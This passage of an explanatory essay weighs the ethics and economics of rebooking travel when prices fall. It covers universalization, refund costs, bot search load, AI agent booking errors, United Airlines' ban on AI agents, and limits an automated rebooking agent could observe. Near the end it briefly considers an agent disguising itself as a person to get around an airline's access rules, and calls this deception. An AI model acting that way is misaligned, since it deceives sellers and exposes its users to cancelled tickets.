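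Many people approach such questions by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Levine and colleagues study this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, using a fishery where a powerful new hook becomes available. One person can use the hook without hurting anyone, but the fish run out if many do. By this reasoning, even one person would be wrong to start using it if enough others would want to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of the research, reports that both adults and children judge in ways consistent with this reasoning.

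The proviso about how many people are interested matters here. Guests are already free to rebook but few do, so rebooking currently passes the test. If software led most guests to rebook, prices could become steadier and flexible bookings more expensive. That would be worse for some travellers, but it is much less serious than an empty fishery, and hotels could reverse it.

### Abuse of trust

A guest abuses a hotel's trust by encouraging it to rely on a promise and then breaking that promise. A refundable reservation alone doesn't do this, because hotels expect some guests to cancel and allow for it in their forecasts. But if a guest phones to say "we are definitely coming, please hold the big room", and the owner turns away another family as a result, cancelling to stay somewhere cheaper would be a breach of trust, even if the free-cancellation deadline were a week away. Rebooking the same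 room at the owner's new, lower price would not be, because the guest still comes.

Customers make a similar complaint about sellers. Michael Schneider, whose company Service rebooked hotel rooms, told Quartz that setting a price and hoping nobody rechecks it is poor business practice and bad for trust. Schneider had a product to sell, and a shop that doesn't tell last week's customers about this week's sale hasn't deceived them. A hotel does more than stay silent if it encourages guests to believe something false about future prices.

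Schwartz suggests that hotels can discourage guests from searching after they book by creating the impression that rates will only go up. This is useful information if it is true, but if the manager expects to cut the price next week, the hotel is misleading guests and would be in no position to accuse them of bad faith for finding the lower rate.

### Hard cases

The couple who save €15 by rebooking three weeks before arrival are easy to defend. They accept a price that the hotel offers to anyone, and the hotel keeps its guests and has plenty of time to fill its other rooms. They would be wrong to lie to get the lower rate, for example by claiming an employee discount from a company where neither of them works.

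Suppose a guest at a five-room inn cancels a €140 booking three hours before the deadline and rebooks at the inn's newly advertised price of €125. The €15 saving is about 2% of what the inn earns on a full night at €140, compared with about 0.1% for a 100-room hotel at the same rate. A considerate guest might let the owner keep the money. But taking a price the inn has advertised isn't wrong, and the late hour matters little because the guest is still coming.

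But a guest who uses the deadline as a threat is acting unfairly by both Wertheimer's test and Goodin's. Suppose the guest phones the owner and threatens to cancel unless the price drops to €90. If the owner has a one in four chance of reselling the room at €125, a cancellation would leave the owner with about €31 on average, so the owner is better off accepting €90. The guest gets that price because the owner has too little time to resell the room reliably. The German mattress buyer also made a threat, but asked only for a price that another shop was already charging.

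A guest who rebooks a €140 room twenty times, saving €2 each time, brings the price down to €100. The saving is no more objectionable than a single €40 one, but the twenty swaps are worse because they waste money on handling. If each swap costs the hotel €1.50 in card fees and staff time, the hotel loses €70, including €30 in handling costs, so that the guest can save €40. A guest who acted only on drops of at least €10 could reach the same price in four swaps, which would cut the handling costs to €6. If the hotel could process swaps for almost nothing, there would be little to object to, unless the guest was doing it to annoy the hotel.

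When an agency rebooks a room and keeps the difference, Kmiecik and Antonio call the practice "even more perverse" than rebooking by guests. The hotel loses the same amount whoever keeps the money, so any extra wrong must be to the traveller. Whether the traveller is wronged depends on what the agency agreed to do. An agency that sells a room for a fixed €140 and would have absorbed any increase in its own cost has taken a risk, and can reasonably keep the gain when its cost falls. An agency that claims to find the best price on the traveller's behalf should pass the saving on or disclose what share it keeps, as Brown University's agency does. Secretly keeping the saving would abuse the traveller's trust, as would moving them to a room with worse cancellation terms without asking.

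A guest who books without being sure they will travel may be using free cancellation for the purpose hotels accept, yet still cost the hotel more than a guest who rebooks at a lower price. They do nothing wrong if they reserve one room, might use it, and cancel as soon as they decide not to come. It is different if they know they won't come, or carelessly wait until the deadline to cancel, because the hotel may turn away people who need the room.

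A reader's letter in Crux's *Is it ethical for me to book multiple reservations then cancel* (2015) describes a worse practice than rebooking for price. The writer reserves several hotel rooms and rental cars under variations of one name, then cancels all but one of each before any charge applies. The writer's husband objects that this takes good, cheap rooms away from other travellers, and the writer replies that other people could do the same. But if every traveller held three rooms, a town with 300 rooms would appear full once 100 people had booked. The false names make the practice worse because they prevent hotels from noticing the duplicates. A couple who hold two rooms under their own names for two minutes while they switch to a lower rate don't make a town appear full or hide the duplicate from the hotel.

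## What automation at volume adds

Free cancellation costs hotels little when few guests use it to get a lower price. Guests at the Portuguese hotels rebooked just under 1% of reservations, probably because most people stop looking at prices once they have booked. Checking again takes a few minutes each time and usually finds no lower price. Software removes this effort, which had kept rebooking rare enough for hotels to offer free cancellation without a rule against rebooking.

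### The refund bill at different claim rates

If the hotel with 60 refundable bookings at €140 cuts its price to €120, it gains €680 from new guests before it gives anything back to existing ones. The cut pays only if that gain exceeds the refunds, which depend on the share of existing guests who claim the lower price.

| Claim rate | Existing guests who rebook | Refunds | What remains of the €680 |
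|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 on average | €12 | €668 |
| 20% | 12 | €240 | €440 |
| 100% | 60 | €1,200 | −€520 |

A manager can ignore a bill of €12. Current claim rates at hotels are probably between those in the first two rows, and the rate in the last row would require nearly everyone to use software. Suppose guests with a price tracker claim 90% of drops and everyone else claims 5%. The cut to €120 would stop paying off once about 61% of refundable guests had a tracker. Consumer services are far below that share (Junova monitored 10,000 flights in most of a year), but a hotel that gets most of its guests from a few corporate programs could reach it much sooner.

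Price-tracking services would start to save guests less in total before then. This again assumes that each euro off the price sells 0.35 more rooms, and that the manager knows the claim rate and picks the most profitable price. At a claim rate of 20%, the hotel cuts the price to about €99, and 12 guests save €41 each, or nearly €500 together. At 34%, it cuts only to about €111, and the total saving peaks at €600. At 60%, it cuts to €133, and 36 guests save €7 each, or about €257 together. Beyond 34%, each additional guest who uses a tracker reduces the total saving for existing guests. The hotel also sells 12 fewer rooms to new guests at €133 than at €99.

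All of this is inferred from a simple model. Real managers don't know their claim rate precisely and would adjust slowly. There seems to be no published evidence yet that price tracking has made any hotel's prices steadier.

### Swaps worth a few euros

A person who values five minutes at €3 won't spend them rebooking to save €2. If software can find the lower price and complete the swap by itself, the €2 saving may be worth taking. Today's services mostly ignore such small drops. Autopilot, for example, waits for an airfare to fall by $20. The claim that cheaper and more capable agents would rebook to save a few euros is therefore an inference.

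Small price drops would matter more than their size suggests, because automated tracking would turn ordinary price movements into a discount. Suppose a hotel's price moves between €135 and €145 with no trend, so guests pay €140 on average. A guest who tracks the price for two months will almost certainly pay €135. If all 60 guests do this, the hotel gives up €300 without deciding to cut its price. The hotel could change prices less often or in larger steps, but they would then match demand less closely.

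### Many agents reacting to one cut

Software that checks prices on a schedule finds a cut for all the bookings it tracks at once, whereas guests who check by hand find it over days or weeks. Brown University's travel agency checks its hotel bookings at 10 a.m., so all its eligible bookings at one hotel could change within minutes.

Suppose the hotel with 60 bookings has 40 empty rooms and cuts its price to €120 just before software checks all 60. If the software books first and cancels afterwards, the first 40 replacements fill the hotel. For a minute or two, it appears sold out to the new guests the cut was meant to attract. Then the software cancels the 40 original bookings. A pricing system that treated both bursts as real changes in demand might raise the price and then cut it again, which would start another round of rebooking.

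Airlines are more exposed because they often release only a few seats at a lower fare. If an airline opens five seats at $400 and software moves five passengers into them from $500 tickets, the airline gives back $500 in total, mostly in credit, and may gain no new customers.

There seems to be no documented case of such a wave. The closest is a remark in Afar that automated searches can tie up seats for other fliers, which is attributed to industry reports without details. Hotels could avoid misreading a wave by matching cancellations to new bookings, and tracking services could prevent most of the wave by spreading their price checks randomly through the day.

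### The load of repeated price checks

The strain on sellers' computers is much better documented, though mostly for searches by people who haven't bought yet. Airlines measure it with the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches for each ticket sold. In *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture*, Burke, who works for the aviation data company OAG, gives rough estimates of 100 to 200 in the early years of online booking and 10,000 to 20,000 in mid-2026.

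Many fare searches require the airline to calculate a new offer, because stored fares go out of date quickly and a price tailored to one traveller can't be reused for another. OAG's chief executive, Filip Filipov, told PhocusWire that "every time somebody looks, it costs cash", and described a future in which an airline spends $200 on searches to sell a $100 ticket. Travelport, which runs a GDS, told the same publication that its hosting costs were rising steeply. IATA's *Look-to-Book* (2025), produced by the airlines' trade association with 14 airlines and a group of technology companies and sellers, also describes growing search volumes as a strain on systems and costs.

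AI agents could add many more searches, because a standing request such as "watch for a deal under €600" generates them day and night until something turns up. Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* describes a traveller, Kiruba Shankar, who used an AI coding agent to pull 881,076 fare options from Etihad's website to find one ticket.

The increase has so far been smaller than forecast, however. In early 2025, the consultant Sebastien Gibergues wrote that AI assistants could push the ratio past 200,000 that year, according to PhocusWire. More than a year later, Burke put it at 20,000 at most and repeated the 200,000 figure as a projection. Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* does report ratios in the hundreds of thousands "in some cases".

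Tracking a booked flight takes far fewer searches than choosing one, because the flight, date and cabin are already known. Hourly checks for 60 days add up to 1,440 searches, about a seventh of the lower figure for searches per ticket sold. Hourly checks on a million bookings would add up to 24 million searches a day, while Travel Weekly cites an IATA figure of 100 billion a day from the bots of large price-comparison sites. A service that tracks 50 passengers on the same flight can cover them all with one search, as long as the airline shows everyone the same price.

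But these searches come after the sale, so the airline pays for them and can only lose revenue from them. Competition between services could also multiply them. When two services track the same ticket, only the first to claim a price drop gets its commission, so each has a reason to check more often than the other. If both checked every five minutes for 60 days, they would make 34,560 searches between them, more than it took to sell the ticket.

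Some engineers think the load is avoidable and results from poor agent design. According to Business Travel News, they believe a well-built agent would evaluate thousands of options itself before contacting an airline's system. Sellers can also refuse pointless requests. Burke reports that one airline testing a filter from Amadeus, another GDS, screened out more than 70% of irrelevant searches.

### Errors that repeat across accounts

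Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) cites a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. It also warns that AI assistants can show a booking as confirmed while it is still pending. The second error is more dangerous for rebooking, because the agent may cancel the old room before the new one is confirmed.

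Those are single errors, but it is fairly safe to infer that they would repeat across many accounts, since a service runs everyone's booking through the same code. Suppose a faulty update affects 400 swaps in one day, each meant to save €15, and all the replacements fail after the old rooms are gone. If the travellers then have to pay €190, they lose €50 each, or €20,000 in total, instead of saving €6,000. A service charging 20% of savings would have earned €1,200 from those swaps and might not be able to repay the losses.

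People also make mistakes, possibly more per booking, but a guest who forgets to cancel a room affects one hotel and is likely to be more careful next time. A service can get some of the same protection by trying each update on a few bookings first and by getting a confirmation from the hotel itself before it cancels anything.

### How well agents book at present

In November 2026, a writer for Afar asked three AI tools for a nonstop flight from the Washington, D.C., area to Cancún. Google's Gemini agent, which clicks through websites as a person would, took 21 minutes to find a $767 JetBlue flight. Google's AI Mode, which searches but doesn't book, found one for $138 less in under ten seconds. Meta's Muse agent found the same cheaper fare in three minutes and offered to book it.

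An agent that misses a fare $138 lower is poor at judging whether a price drop is worth taking. Speed also matters because US airline passengers often have to cancel before they rebook, and few would want to spend 21 minutes without a seat. But this was one search on one route, and Muse did well on it. Rebooking is also easier than the tested task, because the traveller has already chosen the flight.

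The consultancy Bain & Company found similar problems when it tried to book with several European and North American airlines and two large booking sites. None of the tools it used could reliably reach the payment page. Some agents got stuck on details such as date pickers for 10 to 20 minutes before stopping. But Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES* describes an agent from the AI company Perplexity that completed a Southwest booking after pausing for the writer to check the details.

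Agents can therefore complete bookings, but have been unreliable on websites designed for people. They are improving quickly, so these results may soon be out of date. Dedicated price trackers avoid some of these problems because they handle one narrow task and don't need to navigate an unfamiliar site.

### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, before many passengers were using AI agents, United Airlines added a rule to its contract of carriage against using them to make, modify or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from the airline. The rule's definition of an agent, quoted in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026), covers any software or service that acts with full or partial autonomy for a passenger, even if the passenger supervises it and approves what it does. A simple price-tracking program with no AI could fit that definition.

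According to Search Engine Journal, United also changed its website terms so that automated agents need written permission even to search its site or app. Under the new contract, United will cancel without notice any bookings that AI agents have made, changed or serviced, except bookings that agents made before 11 November. The rules also apply to travel agencies and booking sites. United hasn't yet authorised any outside agent.

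United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives security as the main reason for the restriction. A passenger who shares a password with an AI assistant may expose personal information, and the assistant may buy something, change the account or spend miles without the passenger intending it. United adds that automated actions could break federal rules. For example, a person has to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives.

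The concern about passwords is reasonable and applies to any rebooking service that logs in as the passenger. The check-in example doesn't apply to rebooking, and United could have dealt with it by requiring a person to check in. Security doesn't fully explain why the ban covers an agent whose owner approves every step, though a supervised agent may still have access to the account.

United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a commercial reason for the ban at an event in Chicago: "I don't want to create another middleman" (quoted by Travel Noire from The Wall Street Journal). The airline analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News, in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, that United doubtless also wants to avoid paying for a surge of bot searches. Neither the announcement nor these remarks mention passengers claiming fare drops, so the ban is weak evidence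 that airlines are turning against rebooking.

United has so far detected relatively few bookings by AI agents, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Travel Noire. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* gives Uber's figures for the week of Halloween, when agents placed 500 food orders and booked four rides out of 320 million trips and deliveries. In a Skift survey cited by Afar, 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let an AI agent book a ticket for them.

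### Other airlines' policies

Southwest has taken nearly the opposite approach. Since October 2026, customers have been able to search its flights in ChatGPT and then buy them on Southwest's website, according to Travel Noire. This is a change from 2018, when Southwest sued a small site for telling its customers about fare drops, but the airline still controls the sale.

Delta allows AI tools that properly identify themselves to complete certain bookings, and holds customers responsible for authorising them. American allows some tools to help with purchases, but it monitors automated traffic and blocks it when the airline thinks customers need protection. Afar describes Delta's policy more narrowly, saying the traveller must sign in and finish the checkout. If so, software couldn't rebook a Delta flight without the traveller's involvement.

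An agent on Delta's own website causes none of the GDS fees that Delta complains about, so Delta's openness is consistent with its threat to charge travel agencies for rebooking software.

JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, shares some of Kirby's worry. In CNA's *JetBlue president says airlines should follow customers' lead on AI booking agents*, he expects that AI companies could eventually want payment for the bookings they send, but he thinks airlines should accept agents if customers prefer them.

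### What the ban means for rebooking services

The effect depends on how a service gets its prices and on who changes the ticket.

| How the passenger claims a fare drop | Position under United's rules |
|---|---|
| Gets an alert from Google Flights or Kayak, then rebooks in person | Allowed |
| Gets an alert from software that reads fares on United's website | The software needs written permission |
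| Lets software rebook the flight or request a fare adjustment | Prohibited without permission |
| Uses a travel agency that rebooks with another company's AI tool | The agency needs permission |

Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026) confirms that passengers may still use AI fare searches on sites such as Google Flights, as long as a person makes the final booking. A price tracker can therefore still send alerts to United passengers if it gets its fares from a permitted source. Automatic services such as Junova and pAiback are more likely to fall under the ban, because a request to reprice a ticket looks very much like servicing it. A company whose employees contact United manually might fall outside the definition, but it would lose most of the advantage of automation.

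The risk falls mainly on the passenger. Suppose a service wins a $25 credit and keeps 20%, leaving the passenger $20 ahead. If a cancellation by United would mean paying $400 more for a replacement ticket, using the service would lose the passenger money on average when the chance of cancellation was above 5%. For a $100 credit, the threshold would be 20%. These figures leave out the harm of missing an event such as a wedding, which few people would risk for $20. The real chance of cancellation may be much lower, and Search Engine Journal notes that United doesn't explain how it detects agents.

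### Airlines also price by algorithm

Defenders of automated rebooking often argue that sellers automated first. The Next Web's *AI is coming for the cheap seats on your favourite flight route* reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic are adopting AI that reprices flights in real time. Analysts used to follow rules such as raising fares by 20% once a flight was a quarter full. Nearly a dozen airlines use a system from the Israeli company Fetcherr, which says its models draw on dozens or even hundreds of types of variables.

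Frequent repricing strengthens the case for tracking software because it makes checking by hand much less effective. Suppose a fare falls for two hours at a random time of day. A passenger who checks once a day has a one in 12 chance of seeing the lower fare in time to rebook, while software that checks hourly will always catch it.

Airlines also use software to reopen bookings when that benefits them. The Next Web describes a tool from Volantio, used by Japan Airlines, that finds passengers on busy flights who might accept a voucher to travel at another time. The airline can then resell the seat to a late business traveller for $1,000. Unlike a cancellation by the airline, this requires the passenger's agreement, but it still weakens any argument that both sides should treat a booking as settled once the passenger has paid.

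There is little evidence for the claim, made by some supporters of tracking, that airlines use AI to charge each person the most they will pay. In September 2025, the travel blog Live and Let's Fly wrote that United could consider customers' past behaviour when setting prices in miles if it required them to log in, but said this didn't mean United was doing so. By July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into whether airlines use personal profiles to raise fares, according to The Next Web. Delta has denied using personal information to set fares, and Fetcherr says it uses aggregated market data.

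Price tracking would be a poor defence against personalised pricing, because a tracker that searches without logging in finds the public fare, which may not be the one its customer would get.

Tracking could also hurt people who haven't booked yet, even if it restores balance for those who have. They would lose cheaper seats if an airline's system learned to cut fares less often because of the claims that follow. AI pricing already seems to be reducing bargains on busy routes, though The Next Web reports that it may lower fares on quiet ones. Widespread rebooking could weaken the effect on quiet routes.

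The argument justifies checking an airline's prices often enough to catch real drops, but not checking every five minutes or rebooking for every €2 saving.

### Limits an agent could observe

An agent could follow limits that reduce small swaps, simultaneous reactions, excessive searches and repeated errors, and still rebook. These limits wouldn't reduce sellers' refund bill much, because the agent would still claim most worthwhile price drops. Sellers would have to address that cost through their prices and terms.

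**One live booking per trip.** An agent that holds rooms at three hotels while it waits for the best price keeps two of them from other travellers. It should hold only one booking at a time, except for the few minutes when it is replacing one hotel room with another. If an airline forbids duplicate bookings, the agent should cancel the old flight before rebooking. As a result, the user can't keep a second hotel in reserve and, on some flights, briefly has no seat.

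A minimum saving of €10 per stay would avoid most of the waste from swaps that cost more than they save. Suppose one swap in 100 goes wrong and leaves the user paying for an extra €125 room, an average of €1.25 per swap. If the hotel also spends €1.50 on handling, a swap that saves €2 costs the two sides €2.75. With the minimum, the user misses less than €10 in savings, however many times the price moves, because small drops add up. If the price falls by €4 three times, the agent rebooks after the third fall and saves the full €12.

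**Swaps well before the deadline.** If a replacement fails or the old booking stays active, somebody needs time to fix it before the hotel can charge a penalty. An agent could make its last swap 48 hours before the cancellation deadline. For the couple whose deadline is 6 p.m. on 13 June, that would be the same time on 11 June. With a two-day cancellation deadline, a guest who booked 73 days ahead, the average for Portuguese guests who rebooked, would lose about 3% of the time available for swaps. The share of savings lost might be larger, since some hotels make their deepest cuts late.

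To comply with sellers' access rules, an agent should identify itself where asked, use permitted price sources, and limit its searches to a reasonable number. This protects sellers from the cost of the searches and users from having their tickets cancelled. On United, compliance means alerting the passenger to a fare drop and leaving the rebooking to them. If United passengers took up about half of the savings in their alerts, as TRIPBAM's corporate clients did, a passenger with $200 of fare drops a year would save about $100.

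United still lets passengers search and rebook for themselves, so an agent that disguised itself as a person would be deceiving the airline mainly to save its user some effort. If an airline hid its fares or made cancelling very difficult, passengers could fairly complain that it was using access rules to make a right it had sold them almost unusable.

**Consent to changed terms.** An agent should get the user's consent before accepting a different room, an earlier cancellation deadline, immediate payment or the loss of breakfast or loyalty points. This matters more when software rebooks, because a guest rebooking by hand has a chance to read the new conditions. The user can give some permissions in advance, such as "any room with two beds, as long as I can still cancel until the same day".

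If the agent asks the user before switching to a different room type, the lower price may disappear before the user answers. TRIPBAM estimates that searching for any room in the hotel saves $12 a booking, compared with $3 for searching only for the identical room type. A user who never answered the agent's questions would miss about $9 in savings a booking, though part of that $9 comes from accepting a worse room.
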